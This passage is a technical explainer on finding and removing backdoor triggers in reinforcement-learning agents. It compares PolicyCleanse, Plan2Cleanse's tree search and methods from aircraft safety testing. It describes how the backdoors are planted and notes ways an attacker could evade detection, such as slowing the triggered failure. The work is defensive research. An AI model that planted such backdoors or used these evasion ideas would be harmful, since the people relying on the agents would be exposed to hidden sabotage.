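θ_S is the weights of the opponent's network, and R_T is the target agent's reward. The sum covers the steps in which the opponent is acting and rewards any immediate harm. The last term is the bonus or penalty, which depends on what happens during the wait. With a discount factor γ of 0.995, a bonus of 1000 counts as about 951 after 10 steps and 818 after 40.

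The last term is by far the larger. For a humanoid, success and failure differ by about 1,900 points, while spending ten steps on the ground instead of standing changes the sum by only about 100, ignoring discounting and the smaller rewards.

The bonus also gives no partial credit, so a near miss scores the same as an attempt that was nowhere close. It can still guide the search because the outcome is partly random. If a sequence makes the agent fail with probability p, its average bonus before discounting is 1000 × (2p − 1). Raising p from 30% to 60% therefore raises the average bonus from −400 to +200. This lets the search improve gradually if sequences closer to the trigger cause more failures.

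Guo and colleagues tested this in the early version of the paper. They randomly altered the actions in the planted trigger by larger and larger amounts and showed the altered versions to the Trojan agents, with 1,000 runs for each game. The failure rate was highest for the exact trigger and declined smoothly as the alterations grew. A defender therefore only has to get near the trigger. But the experiment started from the trigger, so it does not show that a search starting far away will find any rise in the failure rate to follow.

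### Results per seed

The experiments covered four settings: Run to Goal with ants and with humanoids, and You Shall Not Pass and sumo with humanoids. Guo and colleagues also tried dozens of times to plant a backdoor in sumo ants, but the agents mostly stood still, and the games ran long and ended in ties.

For each setting, they built 50 Trojan agents and 50 benign ones. They poisoned at least 20% of each Trojan agent's training games. They chose this share to make the attack as effective as possible, so the backdoors are fairly strong. They then ran the search on 500 seeds.

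Within 2,000 iterations, the search found a trigger on at least 11.6% of seeds for ants and 36.6% for humanoids. The Trojan agents' accumulated rewards fell in much the same way after the triggers it found as after the planted ones. By 2,500 iterations, Guo and colleagues had classified every Trojan and benign agent correctly.

Triggers are harder to find in the ants for several reasons. The opponent must produce 40 steps of movement for 8 joints, or 320 numbers, compared with 170 for a humanoid's 10 steps. A triggered ant also loses slowly, so less of the damage shows within the 50-step wait. And the backdoor can be weak. When Wang and colleagues poisoned 20% of an ant's training games, it still won 40.7% of its games after the trigger, compared with about 50% in normal play.

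### From seeds to a verdict

A search can fail on nearly nine seeds in ten and still expose every Trojan agent, because the verdict needs only one success. The success rate (TDSR) applies to seeds, and the verdict to the agent. If each seed succeeds independently with probability q, the chance that at least one of K seeds succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - q)^K$$

At q = 0.116, a single seed misses with probability 0.884, so all K seeds miss with probability 0.884^K, which first drops below 5% at K = 25. The table gives the same calculation for the humanoid minimum and for an 80% success rate.

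| Success per seed | Agents caught with 3 seeds | Seeds needed for 95% | Seeds needed for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.6% | 31% | 25 | 38 |
| 36.6% | 75% | 7 | 11 |
| 80% | 99% | 2 | 3 |

With 500 seeds, a search that succeeded on only 1% of them would catch 99.3% of Trojan agents. A search can therefore classify agents perfectly while failing on most seeds, so the success rate per seed is the better measure for comparing methods.

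In a separate experiment, Guo and colleagues tested how many seeds the search needs. For each of 50 agents, they picked K seeds at random 1,000 times and counted how often at least one of the K seeds yielded a trigger. One seed was enough about 80% of the time in three of the four games. With three seeds, they detected every backdoor.

These figures are consistent. If each seed succeeds 80% of the time, three seeds would be enough to detect 99.2% of agents, which would look like 100% on a graph. At the reported minimum success rate of 11.6%, three seeds would detect fewer than a third, so the searches in this experiment must have succeeded far more often than that.

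The gap may partly reflect differences between the agents, since the main results include Trojan agents that stand still or move at random when triggered, and their triggers were harder to find. Guo and colleagues do not say which agents produced the minimum of 11.6%, but it was probably these. The length of the search may also differ. Chen and colleagues, who re-ran PolicyCleanse in 2026, attribute its success rate of about 80% on humanoids to searches of 3,000 episodes. A defender who doesn't know how strong the backdoor is should plan for at least 25 seeds, since three were enough only under favourable conditions.

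The formula can still overestimate the detection rate when q is an average over many agents. Suppose the search succeeds on 23.2% of seeds for half of the Trojan agents and never for the other half. The average is 11.6%, but no number of seeds will expose more than half of the agents. In the experiment with few seeds, one seed caught 80% of agents and adding two more helped, which suggests that the remaining 20% were not all undetectable.

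A search may fail on one seed and succeed on another partly because the starting position differs. In the early version, Guo and colleagues report that Trojan behaviour can be activated from only about 70% of starting states, so a defender who used a single seed might have picked one where it could not be activated.

Pooling seeds also raises the false-alarm rate, by the same formula. If a search on a clean agent produced a false trigger on one seed in 1,000, a defender using 25 seeds would wrongly flag 2.5% of clean agents, and a defender using 500 seeds would wrongly flag 39%. Guo and colleagues found no triggers in their benign agents, so they did not have this problem, but a defender with a noisier failure test might.

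The early version has a stricter rule that would help. Under it, an agent counts as infected only if the share of successful seeds exceeds a threshold, for example 10%. But this rule would miss some backdoors. A Trojan agent with a success rate of 11.6% would escape it about 15% of the time with 500 seeds, and about 43% of the time with 25. A sensible compromise is to run more seeds after the first success, and to call the agent infected only if the successes continue.

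### Which triggers are easier to find

Guo and colleagues varied the length of the planted trigger from 10 to 50 steps without changing the search settings. The search worked at every length and succeeded on more seeds when the trigger was longer. The humanoid opponents acted for only 10 steps, so a short sequence can substitute for a planted trigger several times its length.

The way BackdooRL records its training games may explain this. In Wang and colleagues' program, the flag marking the trigger turns on at the trigger's first action. If the agent starts to fail at that moment, the recordings contain many examples of failure after only part of the trigger, so the final network learns to respond to fragments. A longer trigger has more fragments for a search to find. An attacker could make the search harder by choosing a very short trigger, but short triggers generally did less damage in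 Wang and colleagues' tests.

The length of the wait affects the search even more. If the wait is too short, the opponent may perform a working trigger and still be penalized because the agent has not fallen yet. PPO then makes the correct movements less likely. Guo and colleagues compared waits of 20 to 60 steps using 60 seeds per agent. With that many seeds, a 5% success rate per seed would be enough to detect 95% of agents. So where a noticeable share of agents went undetected with a shorter wait, the search must have failed on nearly every seed for those agents.

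A 50-step wait is long enough to catch BackdooRL's fast failures but too short for slower ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a humanoid that took no action lasted 61 to 110 steps on average, depending on the game. A Trojan agent that just stands still after the trigger may therefore still be standing when the 50 steps run out, and the search would miss it. An attacker who knows about the wait can exploit it by slowing the failure, as Guo and colleagues confirmed in a test.

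Trojan agents that stand still or act at random also often don't fail at all. The highest failure rate for such ants is 39.4%, which means the opponent receives the penalty in about 61% of rollouts and its average bonus is −212. That is still well above the −1000 for a sequence that never works, so working sequences get a higher reward on average, but the opponent needs many more rollouts to tell a good sequence from a bad one. For humanoids, the failure rate is up to 75.9% and the average bonus is as high as +518, which makes good sequences easier to distinguish.

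In sumo, by contrast, almost any odd behaviour could make the Trojan wrestlers fall, so an opponent with random starting weights could set off the backdoor before it had learned anything. We can therefore learn little from the sumo results about whether training the opponent helps. To measure that, Guo and colleagues would have needed to try random movements on the same Trojan agents, and Chen and colleagues point out that Guo's team did not.

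### Searching without the weights, repairing with them

PPO can train the opponent with only black-box access to the target agent. It is a gradient method, but it computes gradients only for the opponent's network, which the defender built. PPO also needs estimates of how much better an action was than expected. According to *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026), it usually gets them with the help of a learned value function, which here also belongs to the opponent. The target agent only has to receive observations and return actions, so the search needs none of its weights.

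Unlike the search, the removal step retrains the agent. In the early version, Guo and colleagues reject the simple approach of letting the agent practise against the opponent that found the trigger, because it would be resource-intensive and likely to weaken the agent against normal opponents. It would also require the agent's value network, but suppliers typically release only the policy.

They correct the agent's mistakes instead. They take the recorded games in which a pseudo-trigger made the agent fail and go through the agent's actions one at a time. For each action, they use the simulator to search for the replacement that gives the highest return from that point on. If a clean agent is available, they can use its action as the replacement. They then train the target agent to imitate a mixture of these corrected games and normal games that it played against itself.

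With equal amounts of data, this repair beat Wang and colleagues' further training on normal games in all four settings, by at least 3% in win rate. In a test on one Trojan agent, averaged over 10 runs, the repair worked best with about 1,500 pseudo-triggers in the humanoid games. The ant games needed fewer, and using more than 1,000 made the repaired agent worse. The search therefore has to find many working sequences for the repair, though one is enough to judge that an agent has a Trojan.

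### How an opponent gets stuck

An opponent trained by PPO learns from the movements it tries, which are mostly variations on what it already does. If every small variation lowers its reward, it keeps its current behavior, even if a very different sequence would earn far more. Such behavior is a local optimum, and the rewards in PolicyCleanse make it easy for the opponent to get stuck in one.

Until the first success, every rollout ends with the same penalty, so the opponent cannot learn from it which of its sequences came closest. Only the rewards from the acting phase can guide the opponent. Those rewards contain little information about the backdoor, because a Trojan agent takes dozens of steps to show that it is failing. They mostly reflect ordinary interference, such as the opponent getting in the target agent's way.

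Suppose an ant opponent can make the target agent lose 60 points by blocking its path, and that one rollout in 1,000 sets off the backdoor by accident, which is roughly the rate for random movements in the ant race. After discounting, a success is worth about 1,640 points more than a failure, which averages to 1.6 points per rollout, far less than the 60 from blocking. The opponent will most likely learn to block. It then tries other movements less often, so its chance of finding the trigger falls further. A lucky rollout may still earn the bonus, but PPO limits how far a single update can move the opponent towards it.

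The search may also be harder because the opponent represents a sequence indirectly, through the weights of a network. The network has two layers of 64 units, so for a humanoid it uses about 30,000 weights to produce 170 numbers. It has no memory or clock, so its movements can change over time only when its observations change. A change to the weights that improves the third step may therefore make the seventh worse. However, this design lets the opponent adapt when the target agent moves slightly differently from one rollout to the next.

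Chen and colleagues argue for searching over action sequences directly, without training an opponent, partly because training can get stuck in local optima. This could plausibly explain why some opponents failed, but the researchers did not examine what those opponents had learned. An opponent may instead have run out of iterations, or the backdoor may not activate from that starting position.

Running PolicyCleanse on many seeds helps with both kinds of failure, because each seed changes the starting position and the opponent's initial random weights. Guo and colleagues did not test the two separately. A defender could do so by training several new opponents from a starting position where the first one failed. If some succeed, the first opponent was stuck. If all fail while searches on other seeds succeed, the starting position is the more likely cause.

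## Searching with a tree of possible actions

A defender can also search for a trigger without training an opponent, by trying movements one step at a time and recording where each led. Plan2Cleanse does this with Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method best known from computer Go. Because the search doesn't have to adjust an opponent network, it can jump from one movement to a completely different one, and it keeps a record of any sequence that worked, even once.

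### How a tree search works

A Go program that cannot judge a position can play the game to the end many times with random moves and look at the results. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Coulom, 2006) combines these random games with a tree. The root is the current position, each branch is a possible move, and each node is the position that move leads to. The program records how many games have passed through each node and what they scored. Moves that have scored well get more of the later games, so the tree grows deepest where play looks most promising.

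Each round of the search has four stages. The program starts at the root and follows branches down to a node to extend. It adds a new branch there. It then plays on from the new position to the end of the game or to a cut-off. Finally, it uses the result to update the value of every node on the path back to the root.

In Plan2Cleanse, each node is a simulator state and each branch is one opponent action lasting a single step. A path of ten branches from the root is therefore a ten-step candidate trigger. The target agent has no branches because the search treats it as part of the environment.

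To try a second continuation from the same node, the defender has to restore the simulator to its state at that node. For a BackdooRL agent, that state includes the agent's memory, which holds what it has seen of the trigger so far. If the defender restored the robots' positions but cleared the memory, the agent would have no record of the trigger actions already played. A defender who runs the policy on their own computer can save the memory without understanding its contents. One who can only query the policy through a service may have to replay the whole path from the root.

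### Choosing among infinitely many movements

A player on a 9-by-9 Go board has at most 81 points to choose from, but a humanoid opponent chooses 17 continuous numbers at every step, which allows infinitely many actions. *Continuous Monte Carlo Graph Search* (2022) notes that ordinary tree search is infeasible in such cases because it would never finish trying every action at the root once. The search therefore needs a rule for picking the few actions it will try.

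Plan2Cleanse adapts a rule from Kim, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Monte Carlo Tree Search in Continuous Spaces Using Voronoi Optimistic Optimization*. With probability ω, the search draws a new action uniformly from everything the opponent's body allows. Otherwise, it draws one from the region around the best action tried so far at that node. This region is a Voronoi cell, which contains every action that is at least as close to the best action as to any other action already tried there:

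$$\mathcal{V}(a^{(i)}) = \{a : \|a - a^{(i)}\| \le \|a - a^{(j)}\| \ \text{for all } j \ne i\}$$

Kim and colleagues draw random points until one lands closer to the best action than to any other. This avoids working out the borders of the cells, which would be hard in 17 dimensions. Each new action takes over part of the space, so the cell around the best action shrinks and later samples tend to fall nearer to it.

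This shrinking is slow when there are many joints. A region half as wide in each of 17 dimensions has 1/131,072 of the volume, so after a few dozen tries the best cell still contains movements very different from the best one. Kim and colleagues found that sampling from a bell curve centred on the best action was effective. Chen and colleagues set a sampling radius of 0.1, presumably for the same reason.

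Kim and colleagues tested the Voronoi rule on problems that resemble a trigger search in some respects. One was a function that is mostly flat and rises only near its maximum. Methods that divide up the whole space spent many attempts on the flat part, while the Voronoi rule concentrated on a region as soon as one attempt there scored slightly better.

Kim and colleagues also compared tree searches with PPO, the method that trains PolicyCleanse's opponent, on a simulated robot that packs boxes into a room. Given the same amount of simulated experience, PPO packed at most 8 boxes, while the Voronoi tree search packed as many as 15 and other tree searches 12 or 13. They attribute PPO's poor result to rare, delayed rewards, and PolicyCleanse's bonus is also rare and delayed. This is some independent support for using a tree, although the robot's actions had at most 9 dimensions and its simulator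 had no randomness.

### A small search by hand

After each rollout, Plan2Cleanse updates the value of an action with the formula

$$\hat{Q}(s_t, a_t) \leftarrow -R_t + \gamma \max_{a_{t+1}} \hat{Q}(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})$$

where R_t is the target agent's reward at that step. The value of an action is its own immediate score plus the discounted value of the best action tried after it. The other actions tried after it have no influence.

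Suppose the opponent has a single joint, so its action is one number between −1 and 1. The search is two steps deep, and the discount factor is 0.9. An undisturbed target agent earns 5 points a step, which gives a step score of −5. The table shows five rollouts with invented numbers. Its last two columns give the value of −0.7 as the first action, under Plan2Cleanse's rule and under a rule that averages all the rollouts that start with it.

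| Rollout | First action | Second action | Step scores | Total | Value of −0.7, best | Value of −0.7, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | −3, −3 | −5.7 | – | – |
| 2 | −0.7 | 0.2 | −5, −5 | −9.5 | −9.5 | −9.5 |
| 3 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −5, +10 | 4.0 | 4.0 | −2.75 |
| 4 | −0.7 | −0.5 | −5, −5 | −9.5 | 4.0 | −5.0 |
| 5 | −0.7 | −0.2 | −5, −5 | −9.5 | 4.0 | −6.1 |

In the first rollout, the opponent gets in the agent's way and slows it a little. In the second, the opponent's movements have no effect, so 0.6 looks like the better first action. The third rollout still starts with −0.7 again, draws a new second action uniformly at random, and the agent falls. The total is −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4, so −0.7 now looks like the better first action.

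The search now samples near the second action that worked. The actions tried at this node are 0.2 and −0.4, so the cell around −0.4 runs from −1 to their midpoint, −0.1. The fourth rollout draws −0.5 from this cell, and nothing happens. The cell then shrinks to between −0.45 and −0.1, and the fifth rollout draws −0.2, again without success.

Plan2Cleanse's rule keeps the value of −0.7 at 4, and the search continues to explore from there. Averaging lowers that value to −6.1, below the −5.7 of the action that merely gets in the way, so the search would now favour blocking even though the agent had already fallen in an earlier simulation.

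Chen and colleagues do not specify in their pseudocode how the search picks the node to extend. This matters because a search that always followed the current best branch would never have returned to −0.7 for the third rollout.

### The best score and the lucky score

The goal is to find the single action sequence that makes the agent fail. Passing the maximum result up the tree preserves that sequence's result, which an average would dilute with results from other sequences that share its first steps. Averaging dilutes it most when the trigger is rare, because nearly all of those other sequences are harmless.

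The drawback of using the maximum is that one lucky rollout can give a poor action a high value. If the agent in the example fell in the third rollout by accident, the action −0.7 still keeps its value of 4. Chen and colleagues' pseudocode keeps the larger of the old and new values, so later rollouts never lower a lucky score. If 1,000 sequences are equally harmless and their scores are drawn from the same normal distribution, the highest score is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

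Coulom measured both errors in 9-by-9 Go by comparing a position's estimated score with the estimate from a search with twice as many simulations. After 128 simulations, the maximum was too high by 37 points on average and the mean was too low by about 3. After 262,144 simulations, the maximum was too high by 0.25 and the mean too low by 0.58. The maximum's errors were typically larger than the mean's until somewhere between 32,768 and 65,536 simulations.

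Plan2Cleanse has at most 1,000 episodes per search, so by Coulom's measure it switches to the maximum far too early. A Go program has to commit to a move, and an overrated move can lose the game. A defender can instead replay a promising sequence and discard it if the agent doesn't fall, so an overrated sequence wastes simulation but doesn't lead to a false accusation. The waste can still be considerable, because as long as a lucky action leads at its node, a share 1 − ω of the new actions drawn there will land near it.

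Plan2Cleanse also has to deal with randomness, which the Voronoi method was not designed to handle. Kim and colleagues pass the maximum score up the tree because their environment is deterministic, so repeating the same actions always gives the same score. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (2020) extends the idea to uncertain environments and notes that the original tree version covers only deterministic problems. A BackdooRL agent acts partly at random, and the defender can fix its random draws during the search but not during the replay.

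There are compromises between the two rules. *A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) uses a power mean,

$$\left(\sum_i \frac{n_i}{n}\, x_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

where x_i is the value of action i and n_i/n is its share of the visits. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the maximum. For ten equally visited actions, nine worth 10 and one worth 100, the average is 19, the power mean with p = 4 is about 56, and the maximum is 100. The values must not be negative, so a defender would have to add a constant to the reversed rewards first. Researchers are still developing the idea, for example in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026). It would suit a defender whose target agent often stumbles by itself.

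### The three-way comparison

Chen and colleagues compared Plan2Cleanse with their own rerun of PolicyCleanse and with a search that draws every action uniformly at random. They built 10 Trojan policies for each environment using BackdooRL's method, mixing 2,000 normal episodes with 500 poisoned ones. Some triggers were hand-designed movements, such as bending a limb, and others were random action sequences. They ran each search method with 500 seeds and up to 1,000 episodes per seed.

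The environments were the two versions of Run to Goal and the simulated wireless network. For the network, Chen and colleagues made agents with three levels of responsiveness. The trigger activates the backdoor in almost every evaluation of highly responsive agents, but rarely in minimally responsive ones. The table gives the final success rate per seed (TDSR).

| Setting | Plan2Cleanse | PolicyCleanse | Random search |
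|---|---|---|---|
| Run to Goal (ants) | 0.946 | 0.595 | 0.586 |
| Run to Goal (humanoids) | 0.997 | 0.609 | 0.030 |
| Wireless, high response | 0.936 | 0.949 | 0.013 |
| Wireless, moderate response | 0.906 | 0.484 | 0.020 |
| Wireless, minimal response | 0.735 | 0.121 | 0.015 |

On ants, training an opponent with PolicyCleanse was barely better than moving at random. The two rates differ by 0.009, which is not meaningful given standard deviations of 0.175 for PolicyCleanse and 0.235 for random search. Chen and colleagues suggest that ants have a more limited range of movement, so random actions have a fair chance of setting off the backdoor.

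At a success rate of 0.586 per seed, four seeds of random search would expose about 97% of Trojan ants if all were equally easy to expose. The large spread suggests that some are harder than others, but a defender examining an ant should still try random movements first, because they need no training and very little code.

Random search is much weaker on humanoids, where it found a trigger on 3% of seeds, or roughly one success in 33,000 episodes. PolicyCleanse, which trains an opponent, succeeded on 61% of seeds with the same number of episodes, so the training clearly helped here. The tree search succeeded on nearly all seeds.

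The humanoid figures also make it harder to explain why Plan2Cleanse succeeded with a reward only at the end of the game. Random movements almost never set off a humanoid's backdoor, so a search without guidance should have failed on most seeds. The final result may still guide the search, because a Trojan humanoid loses about half its games even without a trigger, so some sequences will score better than others long before the search finds one that works. The test used only 30 seeds and should be repeated with random search for comparison.

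### When the trigger rarely fires

On the highly responsive wireless agents, PolicyCleanse did as well as Plan2Cleanse's tree search, scoring 0.949 against 0.936. As the agents became less responsive, PolicyCleanse fell to 0.484 and then to 0.121, while Plan2Cleanse fell only to 0.735. The gap of 61.4 percentage points on the least responsive agents is the largest in the comparison, and Chen and colleagues quote it in their abstract.

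A plausible reason is that the two methods learn differently. When the trigger seldom fires, PolicyCleanse's opponent is penalised even for most of its correct attempts, so it may abandon them. A tree search that stores the best score needs only one success to keep returning to the same part of the tree. If a sequence works in 5% of attempts, 20 attempts at it have a 64% chance of producing at least one success.

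But this explanation is incomplete, because Chen and colleagues accept a sequence only if replaying it reliably causes the failure. A sequence that works 5% of the time would nearly always fail that test. So either some sequences make the minimally responsive agents fail fairly consistently, or the replay test for the network is lenient.

Random search's success rate hardly changed with responsiveness (1.3%, 2.0% and 1.5%). If the less responsive agents simply had fewer working sequences, random search should have done worse on them. Perhaps the agents differ mainly in how much a nearly correct sequence disturbs the network, which would affect a guided search but not a random one. However, these rates represent only about 6 to 10 successes in 500 seeds, which is too few to decide between the two explanations.

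Detection also depended on the strength of the normal connection. Chen and colleagues grouped the wireless scenarios by how far the phones were from the base station. Plan2Cleanse succeeded on 72% of seeds and PolicyCleanse on 40% when the phones were far away and the best possible data rate was under 0.5 gigabytes per second. Detection was harder close to the station, where rates were above 5 gigabytes per second, and the two methods performed about equally. The researchers explain that a strong normal connection masks the harm done by the trigger. A defender who can choose the test conditions should therefore include some in which the agent has little margin for error.

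### Search depth and exploration

The defender must choose the search depth, T, which is the number of steps in a candidate sequence. Chen and colleagues used 60 for ants and 10 for humanoids and the wireless network. When they varied T, the success rate rose with depth and then levelled off, and the network needed less depth than the robots. A defender who doesn't know the trigger's length can therefore set T too high without losing much, at least within the range they tested.

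A deeper search gives the opponent more steps in which to perform the trigger. It also gives the agent more time to fail, since Plan2Cleanse has no waiting period. This test does not separate the two effects, so either could explain a low success rate at a small depth.

For both ants and humanoids, the success rate stayed about the same over a wide range of values of the exploration probability ω. This helps the defender, who has no Trojan agents to tune the search on, but it also makes it unclear how much the Voronoi cells contribute. With ω at 1, the search would draw every new action uniformly and never use the cells. Any advantage over random search would then come from the tree, which lets the search keep the good beginning of an action sequence and vary the rest. If the success rate is still high at that setting, a defender could leave the cells out.

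### What the tree can miss

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a tree search cannot explore every possible sequence, so it may miss low-probability triggers. They add that it is more likely than random search to find them because the reward guides it towards harmful sequences, and that a defender can repeat the search with more seeds.

The reward can't guide the search if a partly correct sequence does the agent no harm. Running the search with three seeds would detect about 98% of the minimally responsive wireless agents if all were equally easy to detect, but no number of seeds will help if the search cannot reach the trigger from any starting position.

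Kim and colleagues prove a bound on the regret, the gap between the best possible score and the best one found, but it offers little reassurance at this scale. The proof assumes a deterministic environment and a score that rises steadily as an action gets closer to the best one. It also requires a number of rollouts that grows exponentially with depth, because every node needs its own set of tries. With only two tries per node, ten steps would take 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rollouts, more than Plan2Cleanse's limit of 1,000, and 60 steps would take about 10¹⁸.

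According to *Provably Efficient Long-Horizon Exploration in Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), early results guaranteeing that regret in tree search grows slowly appear to be wrong because they did not account for how the value of a branch changes as the search below it improves. The paper adds that later bounds still do not show that a search explores the possible states efficiently, which is what a defender looking for a hidden trigger would want to know. The evidence for Plan2Cleanse therefore comes from its experiments.

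### How far to trust the comparison

The PolicyCleanse figures come from the team that developed the rival method, but they do not look unfairly low. On ants, the new average of 59.5% is well above the minimum of 11.6% that Guo and colleagues reported for a set that included weaker backdoors. On humanoids, Chen and colleagues write that the 60.9% they found with a limit of 1,000 episodes fits the original curve, which reached about 80% with 3,000 episodes.

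That limit favours the method that finds triggers sooner. PolicyCleanse was still improving on humanoids when it ran out of episodes, so a longer comparison would have narrowed the gap. But a defender with 3,000 episodes would probably do better to split them among three seeds. Each 1,000-episode seed has a 60.9% chance of success, so at least one would succeed 94% of the time if the seeds were independent, compared with about 80% for one long search. Plan2Cleanse would still be ahead, since it succeeded 99.7% of the time with a single seed. Chen and colleagues report that it also needed fewer simulator steps for each trigger found.

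The wireless results need more caution because Guo and colleagues tuned PolicyCleanse's acting phase and wait on simulated robots, and Chen and colleagues had to choose these settings again for a wireless network. A poor choice could produce a low success rate on the less responsive agents, which give PPO the least to learn from. Their version does work when the trigger fires often, as its near-perfect score on the highly responsive agents shows.

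Every method in the table would reach a verdict with enough seeds. Even random search on humanoids would need only 99 seeds to expose 95% of agents, if all were equally hard to expose. The tree search reaches a verdict on these agents with one or a few seeds, which would matter most to someone who pays for each query or has many agents to check.

Plan2Cleanse appeared in May 2026, and no other group seems to have published a replication. Chen and colleagues have released their code, so anyone with a simulator could rerun the comparison, ideally with a version of PolicyCleanse tuned by its developers.

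All the agents in the table also learned their backdoors by the same method, BackdooRL's, which may be why they respond to sequences that only resemble the trigger. *Fox in the Henhouse* describes a different attack, in which the backdoor gets into an agent through its practice partners. A developer downloads a ready-made agent to train against, and that agent manipulates the learner during ordinary play by subtly rewarding bad habits. By corrupting 3% of the training data, the attack reached a peak success rate above 90% and cut the victim's returns by 80%. Chen and colleagues cite this attack but did not test it. A tree search would get much less guidance from a backdoor that responds only to a very exact sequence, and its success rate could be closer to that of random search.

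## Search methods from the safety testing of aircraft and cars

Engineers used simulators to search for rare failures in aircraft and self-driving cars before anyone planted a trigger in a game-playing agent. The two problems have the same form. The system under test is a black box, the tester can vary its surroundings step by step, and a few of the many possible variations end in a crash. The variations, which engineers call disturbances, include gusts of wind, sensor noise and the movements of other vehicles. In the race between two robots, the disturbances are the opponent's actions.

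*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) divides safety validation into three tasks. Falsification looks for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. Most-likely failure analysis looks for the failing sequence with the highest probability, and failure-probability estimation estimates how often the system will fail. The division is still in use. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) applies it to ships, and the textbook *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026) covers falsification and failure-probability estimation together.

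Searching for a trigger is a kind of falsification, and PolicyCleanse and Plan2Cleanse are two ways of doing it. The other two tasks require a probability for every disturbance. That suits wind and sensor noise but not triggers, because an attacker performs a trigger on purpose, however rare it is in normal play.

### Adaptive stress testing

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) searched for the most likely ways aircraft could nearly collide despite using prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US aviation regulator supplied the prototypes as compiled programs, so the researchers could run them but not see their internal state.

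The search controls how the pilots fly when they have no instruction from the system. At each step it chooses a disturbance x in state s and receives the reward

$$R(s,x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every earlier step} \end{cases}$$

R_E is a bonus for failure, and d is the miss distance, here the smallest distance between the aircraft. The last line measures how likely the disturbance is under a statistical model of normal flight. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among paths that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total.

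Lee and colleagues counted a failure when two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters, using 2,000 simulated flights for each starting position, and in 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters, using 1,000 flights for each. Random simulation of the two-aircraft encounters found none in the same computing time. Some of the three-aircraft failures showed a flaw the developers already knew about, in which the system told all the pilots to climb at the same rate, so the aircraft drew closer without separating vertically.

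The search supplies a seed for the random draws at every step, so it can return to an earlier point by restarting the simulation and replaying the seeds, without having to save the system's hidden memory. With a Trojan agent, this would work only if the defender controlled the agent's random draws as well as the simulator's.

### Why likely paths lead away from a trigger

Suppose a defender uses the same reward against a humanoid and models normal play with a separate bell curve for each of the opponent's 17 joints. A ten-step sequence contains 170 values. In normal play, these values are typically about one standard deviation from the centre of their curves, which lowers the sum of the logarithms by about 85 compared with a sequence exactly at the centre. A trigger whose values are all three standard deviations from the centre lowers the sum by 765.

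The trigger therefore starts 680 points behind normal play. The search will score a harmless sequence higher than a working trigger unless the failure bonus and the miss distance add up to more than 680.

A larger bonus solves only part of the problem. If the opponent can also knock the agent over by running into it, that fall earns the same bonus without the 680-point disadvantage. Lee and colleagues' search treats all failures as equally severe and, once it has found one, looks only for more likely ones, so it would report the collision and drop the trigger. A backdoor stays hidden only if normal opponents almost never perform the trigger, and the reward penalises that rarity.

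The version that works with seeds has another problem because it draws every disturbance from the model of normal play. A value at least three standard deviations out in a given direction comes up about once in 740 draws. All 17 independent joints would reach such values in the same step about once in 10⁴⁹ draws, so the search would never try even the first step of the trigger.

A defender can avoid both problems by treating every movement the opponent's body allows as equally likely. Sequences of the same length then have the same probability, so only the bonus and the miss distance affect the choice between them. The resulting method is close to Plan2Cleanse, whose objective has no likelihood term. The miss distance could be the lowest height of the agent's body during the run.

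Lee and colleagues also developed a differential version, which looks for disturbances that make one system fail but not another. They compared ACAS X with TCAS, the older system it was due to replace. They kept the ten best paths from each of 2,700 starting positions, and 28 of these 27,000 paths ended in a near collision for ACAS X but not for TCAS. When they swapped the two systems' roles, 39 paths ended in a near collision for TCAS but not for ACAS X.

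A defender could use this method to screen out failures that a suspect agent shares with a clean baseline agent for the same game. A failure in only one of them would still not prove a backdoor, because each aircraft system failed in situations that the other handled, even though nobody had planted anything in either.

### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Suppose one random ten-step sequence in a million makes an agent fall. A tester who tries 6,000 random sequences has a 0.6% chance of seeing a fall. Splitting, also called subset simulation, makes such an event easier to reach by dividing it into stages that are each fairly common.

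The tester needs a score that shows how close a run came to failure, such as the lowest height of the agent's body, and sets six levels of it. The sixth is a fall. In this example, a tenth of the runs that reach one level also reach the next:

$$P(\text{fall}) = \prod_{k=1}^{6} P(\text{level } k \mid \text{level } k-1) = \left(\tfrac{1}{10}\right)^6$$

The first batch is 1,000 random sequences, of which about 100 reach level one. The tester copies each of these ten times and changes every copy slightly, undoing any change that takes the run back above the level. This gives a second batch of 1,000 sequences that all reach level one, and about 100 of them reach level two. In the sixth batch, after 6,000 runs in total, about 100 sequences make the agent fall. The tester multiplies the six observed shares to estimate the probability that a random sequence makes the agent fall, and can also examine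 the 100 or so failing sequences.

If the sequences in each batch were independent, the estimate would typically be off by about 23%. Random sampling would need about 18.5 million runs to be as accurate. But copies of the same sequence resemble one another, so a careful tester makes several rounds of changes at each level. Ten rounds would bring the total to 51,000 runs, still far fewer than random sampling would need.

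Now suppose that only the complete trigger has any effect. Every other sequence leaves the agent equally upright, apart from small wobbles. The 100 sequences that continue to the second batch were selected by luck or because the opponent bumped into the agent, so changing them slightly brings the search no closer to the trigger. The intermediate levels therefore no longer help, and the chance of finding the trigger in 6,000 runs is back to about 0.6%.

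Between these extremes, the outcome depends on how many sequences are close enough to the trigger to have some effect. If one random sequence in 1,000 makes the agent stumble, the first batch has a 63% chance of containing at least one, and splitting can proceed from there. If only one in 100,000 does, the chance is 1%. BackdooRL's agents probably show some partial effects that can guide the search, since they also respond to altered versions of their triggers.

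A score that records only whether the agent fell causes the same problem. For this reason, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) chose not to use subset simulation in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*. Their humanoid fell about once in 110,000 episodes, and a yes-or-no score could not have guided the search until the first fall.

### Smoother stages

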